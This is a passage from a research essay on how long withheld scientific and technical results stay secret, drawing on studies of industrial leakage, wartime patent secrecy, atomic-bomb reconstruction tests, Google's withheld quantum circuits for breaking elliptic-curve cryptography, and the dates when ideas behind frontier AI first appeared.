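In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1991) asked research executives in seven American industries what share of their firms' new products from 1975 to 1985 would have been impossible, or substantially delayed, without academic research from the previous 15 years. The average was about 11 percent, and industry figures ranged from 1 percent in oil to 27 percent in drugs. These are executives' opinions, and the 15-year limit leaves out older science that everyone in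 an industry takes for granted.

A similar limit caused a well-known disagreement in the 1960s. In Project Hindsight, the US Department of Defense had teams of specialists compare 20 recent weapons and other military systems with predecessors from 10 to 20 years earlier. The teams traced the origins of the new technology to 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it. They classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science, and only two events came from research with no practical aim. Sherwin and Isenson add in *Project Hindsight* that only 10 percent of the innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier systems.

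TRACES, a 1968 study sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, reached the opposite conclusion. It traced five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, back over several decades. About 70 percent of the 341 events it identified came from research with no practical aim, and that research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

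The two results are compatible. Hindsight counted only what the new system had and the old one lacked, so it left out any science that both systems relied on. It also classed research by its purpose, so a scientific result produced for a weapon counted as applied. TRACES looked back far enough to include the older science, but its sponsors chose only five innovations. The sponsors of both studies also had an interest in the results they got.

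Together, the two studies suggest that the basic science behind a technology is often decades old, while most of the ideas that make a particular system work come shortly before or during its development. The atomic bomb fits this pattern on a much shorter timescale. Neither study was designed to measure how many of the later ideas were published openly, and many of those in Hindsight probably weren't, because they came from military work.

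### How quickly rivals learn industrial secrets

In 1985 Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals learned about new technology. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

Mansfield's figures are often a good reason to doubt that a company can keep a secret for long, but rivals can take apart the products a company sells, and GCHQ and the wartime weapons laboratories sold nothing. Firms may also reveal more than they have to. The economist Evgenii Fadeev presents evidence that knowledge spreads through business relationships, and argues that firms have significant control over it and share it selectively with suppliers and customers. If he is right, Mansfield's figures partly reflect how much firms chose to share, and a firm with a stronger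 reason for secrecy might keep its secrets better.

Rivals who know how a product works still have to spend time and money to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had specialized know-how that patents do not disclose. Leaked knowledge therefore saved rivals about a third of the cost and time. The study included manufacturing and marketing costs, so the saving on research alone may have been larger.

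Published science takes longer to show up in other people's work than Mansfield's figures might suggest. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common interval before a citation at 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. Mansfield dated when rivals knew something, whereas a citation appears only after somebody has used the knowledge and written up the result, so the difference doesn't mean that secrets travel faster than papers.

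### How often people make the same discovery

Rivals can also reach a withheld result without any leak. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton thought that independent discovery by several people was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries have only one discoverer because everyone else stops working on the problem when the result is published.

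If Merton was right, withholding a result usually gains little time. But we can't tell from a list of duplicated discoveries what share of all discoveries are duplicated. The historian Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance alone could produce such counts. Suppose that scientists search independently, that all ideas are equally easy to find, and that each idea has λ discoverers on average. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of ideas with three discoverers to ideas with two is λ/3. Merton counted 51 discoveries with three discoverers and 179 with two, a ratio of about 0.28, which makes λ about 0.85. In this model, 43 percent of ideas go undiscovered in the period, 36 percent have one discoverer, and 21 percent have two or more. Nearly two thirds of the discovered ideas therefore have a single discoverer,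 who could have kept the idea secret by saying nothing.

The true share of discoveries that others would have made is probably higher, because the calculation counts a scientist who gave up after reading a rival's paper as someone who would never have found the idea. It also doesn't account for some ideas being much easier to find than others. Still, it shows that a long list of simultaneous discoveries can exist alongside many discoveries that nobody else was about to make.

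Recent studies identify pairs of independent discoveries more reliably. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit a protein's structure before they publish it. The database keeps the structure confidential until publication, so if two teams deposited the same structure before either had published, neither could have copied it from the other's paper or database entry. Michaël Bikard finds pairs by looking for papers that later authors regularly cite side by side. He found that patents were less likely to cite a university's paper than a company's paper on the same discovery. This is direct evidence about recognition, because inventors gave the same published idea less attention when it came from a university.

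Some simultaneous inventions are less independent than they look. *The Geography of Duplicated Inventions* (2017) argues that inventors who live near each other are more likely to duplicate recent inventions, because local knowledge flows and competition push them towards the same ideas. Older inventions are more likely to be duplicated over long distances, where inventors are less aware of what already exists. Duplication far away may therefore be better evidence that people can reach an idea independently than duplication nearby, which may be partly due to leaked information.

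### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret and could postpone their patents indefinitely. Staff from four agencies reviewed applications that might matter for defence, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. From 1941 an inventor who disobeyed risked up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, affecting roughly one patent application in 25. Nuclear technology, cryptography and radar had the highest rates, but the orders also covered commercially valuable fields such as synthetic rubber.

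Gross studied whether secrecy reduced later invention, which he measured by how often later patents cited an invention. Simply comparing secret patents with public ones would wrongly suggest that secrecy encouraged later invention, because officials selected important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents therefore received about 2.6 more citations than typical patents from the same technical class and year, which averaged 4.6.

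The end of the programme allows a better comparison. On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all the remaining secrecy orders at once, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. This difference depended on the application date, not on how important officials thought the invention was.

Because inventions from 1940 and 1945 also differed in other ways, Gross first compared each year's secret patents with public ones from the same year and class. This removed anything that affected both groups, such as the growth of a field. He then measured how the gap in citations between the groups changed from 1940 to 1945. If officials preferred important inventions to the same degree every year, that preference raised the citations of secret patents by a similar amount each year, so subtracting one year's gap from another's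 cancels it out and leaves the effect of longer secrecy.

This reasoning fails if officials became more selective as the war went on, because the later secret patents would then have been better inventions. Gross found no sign of this in official records or in features of the patents that predict citations. He also did not find the pattern in patents that officials had reviewed but left public, or in firms' citations to their own patents. Long secrecy should not have affected either, since a firm could still learn from its own secret inventions, but better inventions should have attracted more citations from their owners too.

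For inventors without a contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. Gross found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, and none for the two groups combined. The lost citations would mainly have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The difference faded for later patents, so secrecy seems to have delayed further work on these inventions without causing people to forget them.

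The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked the use in patents and books of 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Until 1945, stems from secret patents did not spread faster than the others, and their use jumped once the office lifted the orders. This is good evidence that little reached print, but it can't show what foreign spies learned. The method would also miss an independent rediscovery described in different words.

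Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost no secret applications. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts, and it had not disappeared by 1960. The 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont contained almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents, but about 10 percent of those from ordinary patents. This difference was gone by 1949.

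The effect on the whole economy may have been small, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The citations are also an indirect measure. The Patent Office began printing them only in 1947, and its examiners chose most of them, so a citation shows that two inventions were related, but not that one inventor learned from the other.

### The break in international science after 1914

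The First World War cut German and Austrian scientists off from those in Britain, France and later the United States. Foreign journals arrived late and international conferences stopped. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied publications in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home.

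Scientists continued to cite the other side's pre-war work, which suggests that they left out the new results because they didn't know about them, rather than for political reasons.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from enemy countries with scientists who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied more on enemy research than American biologists had. The war disrupted both groups, but the results imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the more dependent fields also introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Deaths in the war did not explain the difference, and it remained when the study left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

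Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. In absolute terms, scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others. A country that withholds its best results may therefore slow a rival's best scientists considerably. But the scientists studied had lost conferences and personal contact as well as papers, so a ban on papers alone would probably do less. Both sides also lost access at the same time. Szilard's secrecy scheme of 1939 would probably have harmed the participating laboratories much less, because they would have gone on exchanging manuscripts privately.

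### What happened when information became public sooner

Two changes in American rules provide peacetime evidence. A 1999 law made patent applications filed after 28 November 2000 public 18 months after filing, rather than only when the patent was granted. According to the early summary reproduced in *Measuring value of patent disclosure* (2018), this brought disclosure forward by about two years for most patents. The published study, *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023), gives about a year and a half.

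Many inventors had also patented the same invention in Europe, where the law did not apply. Hegde and colleagues compared the American patents with these European "twins", so differences in the quality of the inventions can't explain what they found. After the change, American patents were cited more often and sooner. In the 2022 working paper, they also found that firms in fields with longer delays in granting patents, which gained most from early publication, increased their research spending. Spending rose by 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay.

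Early publication also changed what people invented. New patents overlapped more with distantly related ones and less with very similar ones. Inventors apparently learned sooner what others were doing, and could build on it or avoid repeating it. Withholding a result therefore leaves more people working on the same problem, which should make independent rediscovery more likely.

Trlifaj studied products, including those that their makers never patented, instead of patents. Companies that want to sell a wireless device in the United States must send the Federal Communications Commission its photographs, circuit diagrams and technical description. In 1998 the commission began posting these documents on a public website. Anyone could already request them individually, so the website only made public information easier to get.

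Trlifaj collected about 347,000 products, identified those that used a new combination of radio frequencies, and counted how many other products used the same combination within five years. For example, a crane controller from October 1998 was the first product to use one frequency range, and three products from other companies and one from the same company followed. Because the first company already knew its own designs, Trlifaj used its later products as a comparison for its competitors' products. He estimates that the use of new technologies roughly doubled over the following ten years.

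This suggests that not everything in the open literature is equally visible. Competitors could already request the documents one at a time, but many evidently made no use of them until they went online. The effect may be specific to products that are easy to copy, and two products with the same frequencies do not necessarily share an important idea. The paper is also inconsistent about who benefited. Its abstract says that foreign competitors gained more than American ones, but its introduction says that American firms gained at least as much.

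Companies reacted to the website by keeping more information secret. The share of applicants asking the commission to keep some documents confidential rose from 9 percent in 1993 to 71 percent in 2003. The benefit to competitors faded over the same years, and Trlifaj suggests that greater secrecy and patenting may be the reason.

### Averages and the rare, dangerous result

All these studies treat further invention as a benefit, but the purpose of keeping a dangerous result secret is to slow further work. Citation data do not distinguish a three-year delay in work on synthetic rubber from the same delay in work on a weapon.

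An average can also hide a few long-lasting secrets, which might be the only ones a censor cares about. If 99 secrets out of 100 leak after a year and the other lasts twenty years, the average is still less than 15 months. Mansfield's figures are therefore compatible with a few secrets lasting as long as differential cryptanalysis did.

The most important inventions are probably also the least typical. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer find that patents closer to science are more likely to be worth either very little or a great deal. Restricting papers should matter most for these inventions, but averages are least informative about them. Gross's results also leave the effect on the most important inventions unclear. Long secrecy affected whether a patent received one or two citations, but he could detect no effect on whether it received many.

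Gross also had to leave out the Manhattan Project patents. The government exempted them from the general release of November 1945, so they lacked the variation in length of secrecy that his method requires. His estimates therefore exclude the secrets the government most wanted to keep, although they cover thousands of other wartime secrets.

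## Tests of what outsiders can reconstruct

One way to test whether a secret can be kept is to give capable outsiders the open literature and see what they work out. Physicists have tried this with the atomic bomb, and in 2026 Google in effect ran a public test with a method of breaking the cryptography behind Bitcoin. Each test covers only one secret, but of a kind that the patent studies had to leave out.

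### The Pennsylvania physicists

In autumn 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish the answer, as a protest against secrecy. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that they had spent the war working on radar, so they had no legal duty to keep the bomb secret. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, led the group of five staff and four graduate students, the youngest of whom was 22. They deliberately gave seminars on subjects outside their expertise. They worked from papers published before the war and from the Smyth Report, and drew their own conclusions where the report was vague.

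By early 1946 they had turned their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*. The head of the physics department wrote in the introduction that any physicist could have worked out everything in the book from Smyth and the recent literature. The chapter on the bomb discussed how to calculate a critical mass and mentioned implosion, which Smyth had left out and the government kept secret until 1951. Even the word "implosion" was taboo among people who had worked on the bomb.

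The publisher consulted two reviewers, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of the book classified. The authors held a press conference against censorship, then agreed to let the department see the manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, recognized that he could not ask the authors to delete particular sentences without telling them which of their guesses were right. He advised the department to say that the book did not involve the project's work and to make no other comment.

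The department did not take his advice. An official went to Philadelphia and said the authors must have seen secret reports, because they knew the rate at which the United States produced plutonium and the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the *New York Times* had quoted Bohr on the plutonium and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. General Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed, and the authors gave in. After further trouble with the new Atomic Energy Commission, the book came out in late 1948. The chapter on the bomb stopped abruptly, and hardly anyone noticed the book.

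The affair is good evidence that outsiders could arrive at the idea of implosion within months of Hiroshima, but weaker evidence that they could do so from papers alone. William Parsons, who had run ordnance work at Los Alamos, suspected that the group had tried out its guesses on physicists who had worked there and learned from their reactions. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". Wellerstein reports no proof of it, but nobody supervised the seminars. The group also described implosion only in a simplified form, and the wartime laboratory had needed much more research to make it work. Soviet spies had already reported the idea to Moscow, so deleting it from the book did not hide it from the Soviet Union, the rival that most worried the American government.

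### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts used the term "Nth country" for whichever state might acquire nuclear weapons next. From spring 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test whether such a state could design a bomb from open sources. Its rules would have answered Parsons's objection. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records.

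David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Both had recently finished doctorates in physics and had one-year posts at the laboratory. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, so that even a few of them would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations.

The participants had to avoid all classified information, but they could have the laboratory run calculations on its computers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because the law made any bomb design secret as soon as they thought of it.

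The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden later said that he looked up the obvious subjects in the library and went from one publication to the next. The physicists chose implosion partly because they found it more interesting, although they could have finished a gun-type design much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who critiqued the design for the official report, remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

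Officials treated the outcome as a success. Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, told State Department colleagues that three young physicists working part-time had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told the physicists their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

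Eby and Germain were less impressed. Livermore's calculations, which used computer codes that the participants did not have, differed from some of the participants' figures, and Eby and Germain thought that confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also quotes Wellerstein, who found nothing in the summary report to imply that anyone except the participants expected the design to work as planned. Government reviewers have removed the passages that might settle the question. The physicists seem to have produced a design that experts took seriously, but nobody without access to the full report can say how well it would have worked.

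The participants were unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also had better computers than most small nations could have offered them in 1964. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of work on explosives, shock waves and reactors published since Los Alamos opened. The experiment therefore tested the open literature of the 1960s, which was much richer than what a German or Soviet physicist could have read in 1940.

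The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications that the physicists used, although every item on it was unclassified. Withholding it makes some sense, because the physicists had to search a whole library without knowing which items would matter, and a reader with the list could skip much of that work.

A country with a bomb design is still a long way from a weapon, because it also needs plutonium. The experiment's report identified plutonium production as the main expense, and estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The country would then have to make and assemble the parts, which requires skills that even the designers might lack. Frank told his audiences that stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder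 to transfer. American students who designed bombs from published information in the 1970s, most famously John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton, wanted to show that governments should guard nuclear material better.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The Nth Country physicists were highly trained and stopped at a paper design. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) instead tested whether novices could do physical laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 participants to work either with the help of language models or with the internet alone. In the language-model group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

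These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the difference could easily be chance. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit or harm from the models. The more informative result is that more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete the sequence, although they could look up anything in the open literature and half could also ask a model to explain it.

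This result would be expected if much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge. A novice may follow a written instruction and still not notice that something has gone wrong. But completion rates alone don't show whether novices failed because they lacked manual skill, planned poorly or had too little time. The language models also dated from mid-2025, and later models may be better at working out what went wrong from a novice's description, which a written protocol cannot do.

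### Google's withheld circuits

The owner of a bitcoin authorizes payments with a secret number called a private key. Software computes a public key by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself the number of times given by the private key, using a special rule for adding points. Everyone can see the starting point and the result, but no ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards to the secret number when it is 256 bits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on this difficulty, and it also protects web traffic, software updates and electronic passports.

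A large enough quantum computer could find the private key with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. No such computer exists yet. The size needed depends partly on how efficiently programmers can turn Shor's algorithm into a circuit, a sequence of elementary operations on qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. They measure this efficiency mainly by counting the circuit's logical qubits, each made of hundreds of physical qubits that correct one another's errors, and its Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the computation takes.

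Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a circuit that needs far fewer resources around mid-2025. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take. This time he met objections. He thought it unlikely but possible that someone would build a suitable quantum computer within years, in which case some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The details could then help attackers more than defenders. The eventual compromise was to publish the resources the attack would take and a proof that the circuits existed, but not the circuits themselves.

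At the end of March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needed at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best previous design had used around 200 million gates and about twice as many qubits. They estimated that breaking a key in minutes would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, a roughly twentyfold reduction.

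They argued that it was now prudent to stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks. They still wanted to publish how much computing power the attacks would need, to persuade people to switch to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. But an unsupported claim could itself damage a cryptocurrency, whose value depends on public confidence, so they needed a way to support it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) added that Google had discussed the disclosure with the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

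### How the proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs the total, 5. Software then produces a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof and be sure the secret numbers add to 5, but nobody can tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

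In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit and the program was a simulator that tested it. The simulator gave the circuit 9,024 random problems in adding two points on the curve Bitcoin uses, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and gates. Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but they can simulate the class that Google's belonged to. The program finished without an error only if the circuit gave the right answers and stayed within the stated limits. Anyone could then verify from a short proof that Google had run the program successfully on some circuit, without seeing the circuit.

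The proof covered only the addition of two points, which takes the most computation in the attack and which Shor's algorithm repeats 28 times. Google's circuit with fewer gates used up to 2.1 million Toffoli gates for each addition. Looking up the points to add takes another 3 × 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 200,000. Multiplying the sum by 28 gives a total of about 64 million, within the 70 million Google claimed. A circuit that passes 9,024 random tests might still fail occasionally, but Shor's algorithm tolerates rare failures.

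In April, Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a false proof that Google's software accepted. The proof appeared to show that Trail of Bits had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which no real circuit could achieve. The forgery relied on two mistakes in the simulator. Google's programmers had turned off some safety checks, presumably to save computing time, so the simulator would carry out certain invalid instructions without counting them. It also let an instruction use the same qubit as both input and output, so a circuit could erase information. A quantum computer could not run such a circuit, because its gates have to be reversible.

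Babbush and colleagues corrected the software in a revised version on 15 April, and the flaw did not affect their scientific claims. But for about two weeks, anyone could have used the flaw to invent a more plausible breakthrough, and the proof would have looked like a genuine one. When a result is withheld, readers have to trust the software that checks it. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator with good documentation, so this way of withholding a result depended on being open about almost everything else.

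### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a complete design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needs about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's but between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. He also released the code so that others could reproduce the result in full.

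Gidney congratulated him and said that Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year. The most demanding step in adding two points is a multiplication, and Google's researchers had published an efficient way to do it some months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney wrote that people only had to read those earlier papers and "put two and two together" to uncover the secret.

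The technique concerns Euclid's algorithm, which reduces a pair of numbers step by step and which programmers use for division in this kind of arithmetic. Earlier quantum circuits tracked several large numbers throughout. The new method runs the algorithm once on a single pair and records only which choice it made at each step. A second stage replays those choices on another pair. This saves space and performs the multiplication directly, without a separate division first. Schrottenloher took the idea from the published work and added his own improvements to the arithmetic.

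The key idea was therefore public before Google withheld anything, and the company kept secret how to apply it to this problem. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* had compared Google's decision in April with the secret memorandum of Frisch and Peierls. The comparison fits better than he may have intended, because Soviet physicists also worked out that secret from a published method, about a year later. Schrottenloher needed only two months, but he knew that an answer existed and roughly what it was.

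Gidney thinks that proofs of this kind would fail even without such a clue in print. Announcing a secret attracts attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that the attention could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. He also objects that the announcement tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

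The dates offer some support for his first two objections, which describe the effect of knowing that a result is feasible. Gidney had his circuit for about nine months before the announcement. No one else published an equally good one in that time, but someone did within two months after the announcement. However, the paper with the crucial technique only came out during those nine months, so other researchers had not had long to use it. Schrottenloher was already a leading specialist in quantum attacks on elliptic curves. A Chinese team also released a space-saving method only days after Google's announcement, so it must have begun work earlier. The announcement probably sped up other researchers' work, but we cannot tell how long the secret would have lasted if Google had said nothing.

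Google also wanted to warn people that the attack now required fewer resources, which it could not do by staying silent. But rivals could learn from the same warning what to look for. In most of the historical cases, the holder of a secret could conceal both the method and its existence, but here the defenders needed to know that the method existed.

The announcement also led to a public contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than a hundred participants, working with AI agents, competed to design the most efficient circuit for adding two points. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. The organizers' software checked every entry, and participants could build on each other's published work. By 26 July they had cut the score from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, half that of Google's better circuit. The contest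 set a slightly easier problem, so the comparison is not strict. But the researchers also adapted the winning circuit to the form that Shor's algorithm needs, and this version still used fewer qubits and gates than Google's. The contest was not entirely separate from Google's project, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both papers.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
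|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted from the best July entry | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Researchers have kept improving the attack. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026) cites a claim by the company Initio Intelligence that the whole attack needs 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates, at most about 40 percent of Google's lower figure.

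A two-month delay did little for Google's purpose. The company aims to finish moving to safer cryptography in 2029, and other organizations may take longer, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for years. Nobody lost money when the secret came out, since nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack. But this was an easy test of withholding for outsiders, because they needed no special equipment and could check their answers with a computer.

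Cryptographers had predicted this from experience. Aaronson says that the ones he most respects told him "the answer is that you publish". A commenter on his post recalled that in 2017 researchers announced an attack on conventional cryptography without giving the details, and someone else worked them out within a week. Software companies normally withhold the details of a security flaw only until they have released a fix and given users time to install it. Cryptocurrencies have no such quick fix, so a short delay is much less useful.

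### Disputed discoveries by AI systems

In autumn 2026 some scientists began to complain that AI systems had reached results the scientists had not yet published. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, describes two such cases within five weeks. One concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on it for about a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who took part as a personal project. On 7 September Buckmaster posted an account of their work online, with a paper solving a simplified version of the problem. The next day OpenAI announced that its agents had found a solution to the full problem.

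Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have trained its models on material that he and Alpöge had typed into its tools. OpenAI denied this, saying that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence, through training or otherwise, from the prompts Buckmaster sent in the two months before the announcement. It also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had access to the mathematicians' work before it became public.

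The other dispute began two weeks later, when Anthropic announced that agents using its model Claude had found repeated stretches of DNA in certain viruses, similar to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a doctoral student at the University of Copenhagen, told the *New York Times* that he had studied similar patterns for several years without publishing his results, and had often used Claude in his research. He asked whether his team's conversations had ended up in the model's training data. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

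Independent rediscovery is a plausible explanation for both cases, because an AI company can set many agents to work on a well-known problem. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organization in California, expects scientists to lose such races because AI systems can find the answers themselves, even without being given unpublished work. The nearly simultaneous announcements about Navier–Stokes are also weak evidence of copying, because a company that already had a solution would have had good reason to announce it as soon as it saw a competitor's post.

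Leakage is also plausible, because in both cases the scientists had used the company's own tools during their research. The companies' replies count against it, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's statement about Buckmaster's prompts covered only two months of a roughly year-long project, though OpenAI also made the broader claim that its researchers and agents had no access to the work. An independent investigator would need to know what each company trained its models on, which prompts it kept, and when its agents first found the result. Without those records, neither case is reliable evidence of how quickly AI can rediscover a secret.

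Some scientists have started taking precautions without waiting for an answer. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive biology at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to find errors in code, and first replaces variable names with generic labels so that the code does not reveal details of her experiments. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland has forbidden his students to enter protected information into language models. Such precautions should help if leakage was the cause, but they will make no difference if the systems can reach the results unaided.

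According to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk published on 13 November that secrecy would no longer be as effective a defence. The Japanese journalist who reported the talk reasons that a company or state with capable AI could develop the same technology as a rival without having to steal it.

The quantum contest supports this argument better than either dispute, because its participants left a public record of how they and their agents made progress. But the contest started after Schrottenloher had published his design, so it is evidence that AI can help people improve on a known idea, not that it can recover a hidden one. The agents also had software that scored every attempt. AI should erode secrecy fastest for ideas that a computer can check, such as circuits and mathematical proofs. Where testing an idea takes a reactor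 or months of laboratory work, a rival with the same AI would still have to do the experiments.

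## Where the ideas behind frontier AI first appeared

Most ideas about how to build an AI system are easy to write down but expensive to test, because the only convincing test is to train a large model. For years the companies that could afford such tests also published much of what they learned. It is therefore often possible to date an idea to the month and compare that date with the release of the first leading system that used it. A leading system here means a general-purpose model that was among the best available when its maker released it.

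### Six ideas and their dates

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Older networks took in tokens one after another, which made training slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, which uses a calculation called attention to let each token draw directly on others. The transformer translated English into German better than any earlier system and took much less time to train. Nearly all the paper's authors worked at Google, but OpenAI used the design to build the first GPT model a year later.

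In the same month, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a system from human feedback. People compare two outputs and choose the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The main system then learns to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. The team tested this method on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

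Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as the model, its training data and its training compute grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version in January 2020. They estimated that a model with ten times as many parameters makes about 16% less error, as long as data and compute don't run short. Companies could now estimate how much better a bigger model would be before paying to train it.

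A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This allows a model to be larger without more calculation for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The idea dates from 1991, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and other Google researchers applied it to very large language models in January 2017.

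A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published a simple, related method in March 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning for many problems, and they trained it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

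An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A transformer with recurrent depth passes the token through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) found that this improved on the standard transformer in translation and in a range of language and algorithmic tasks.

| Idea | First public statement | First leading system known or reported to use it | Lag |
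|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 1 year |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Scaling laws | January 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 months |
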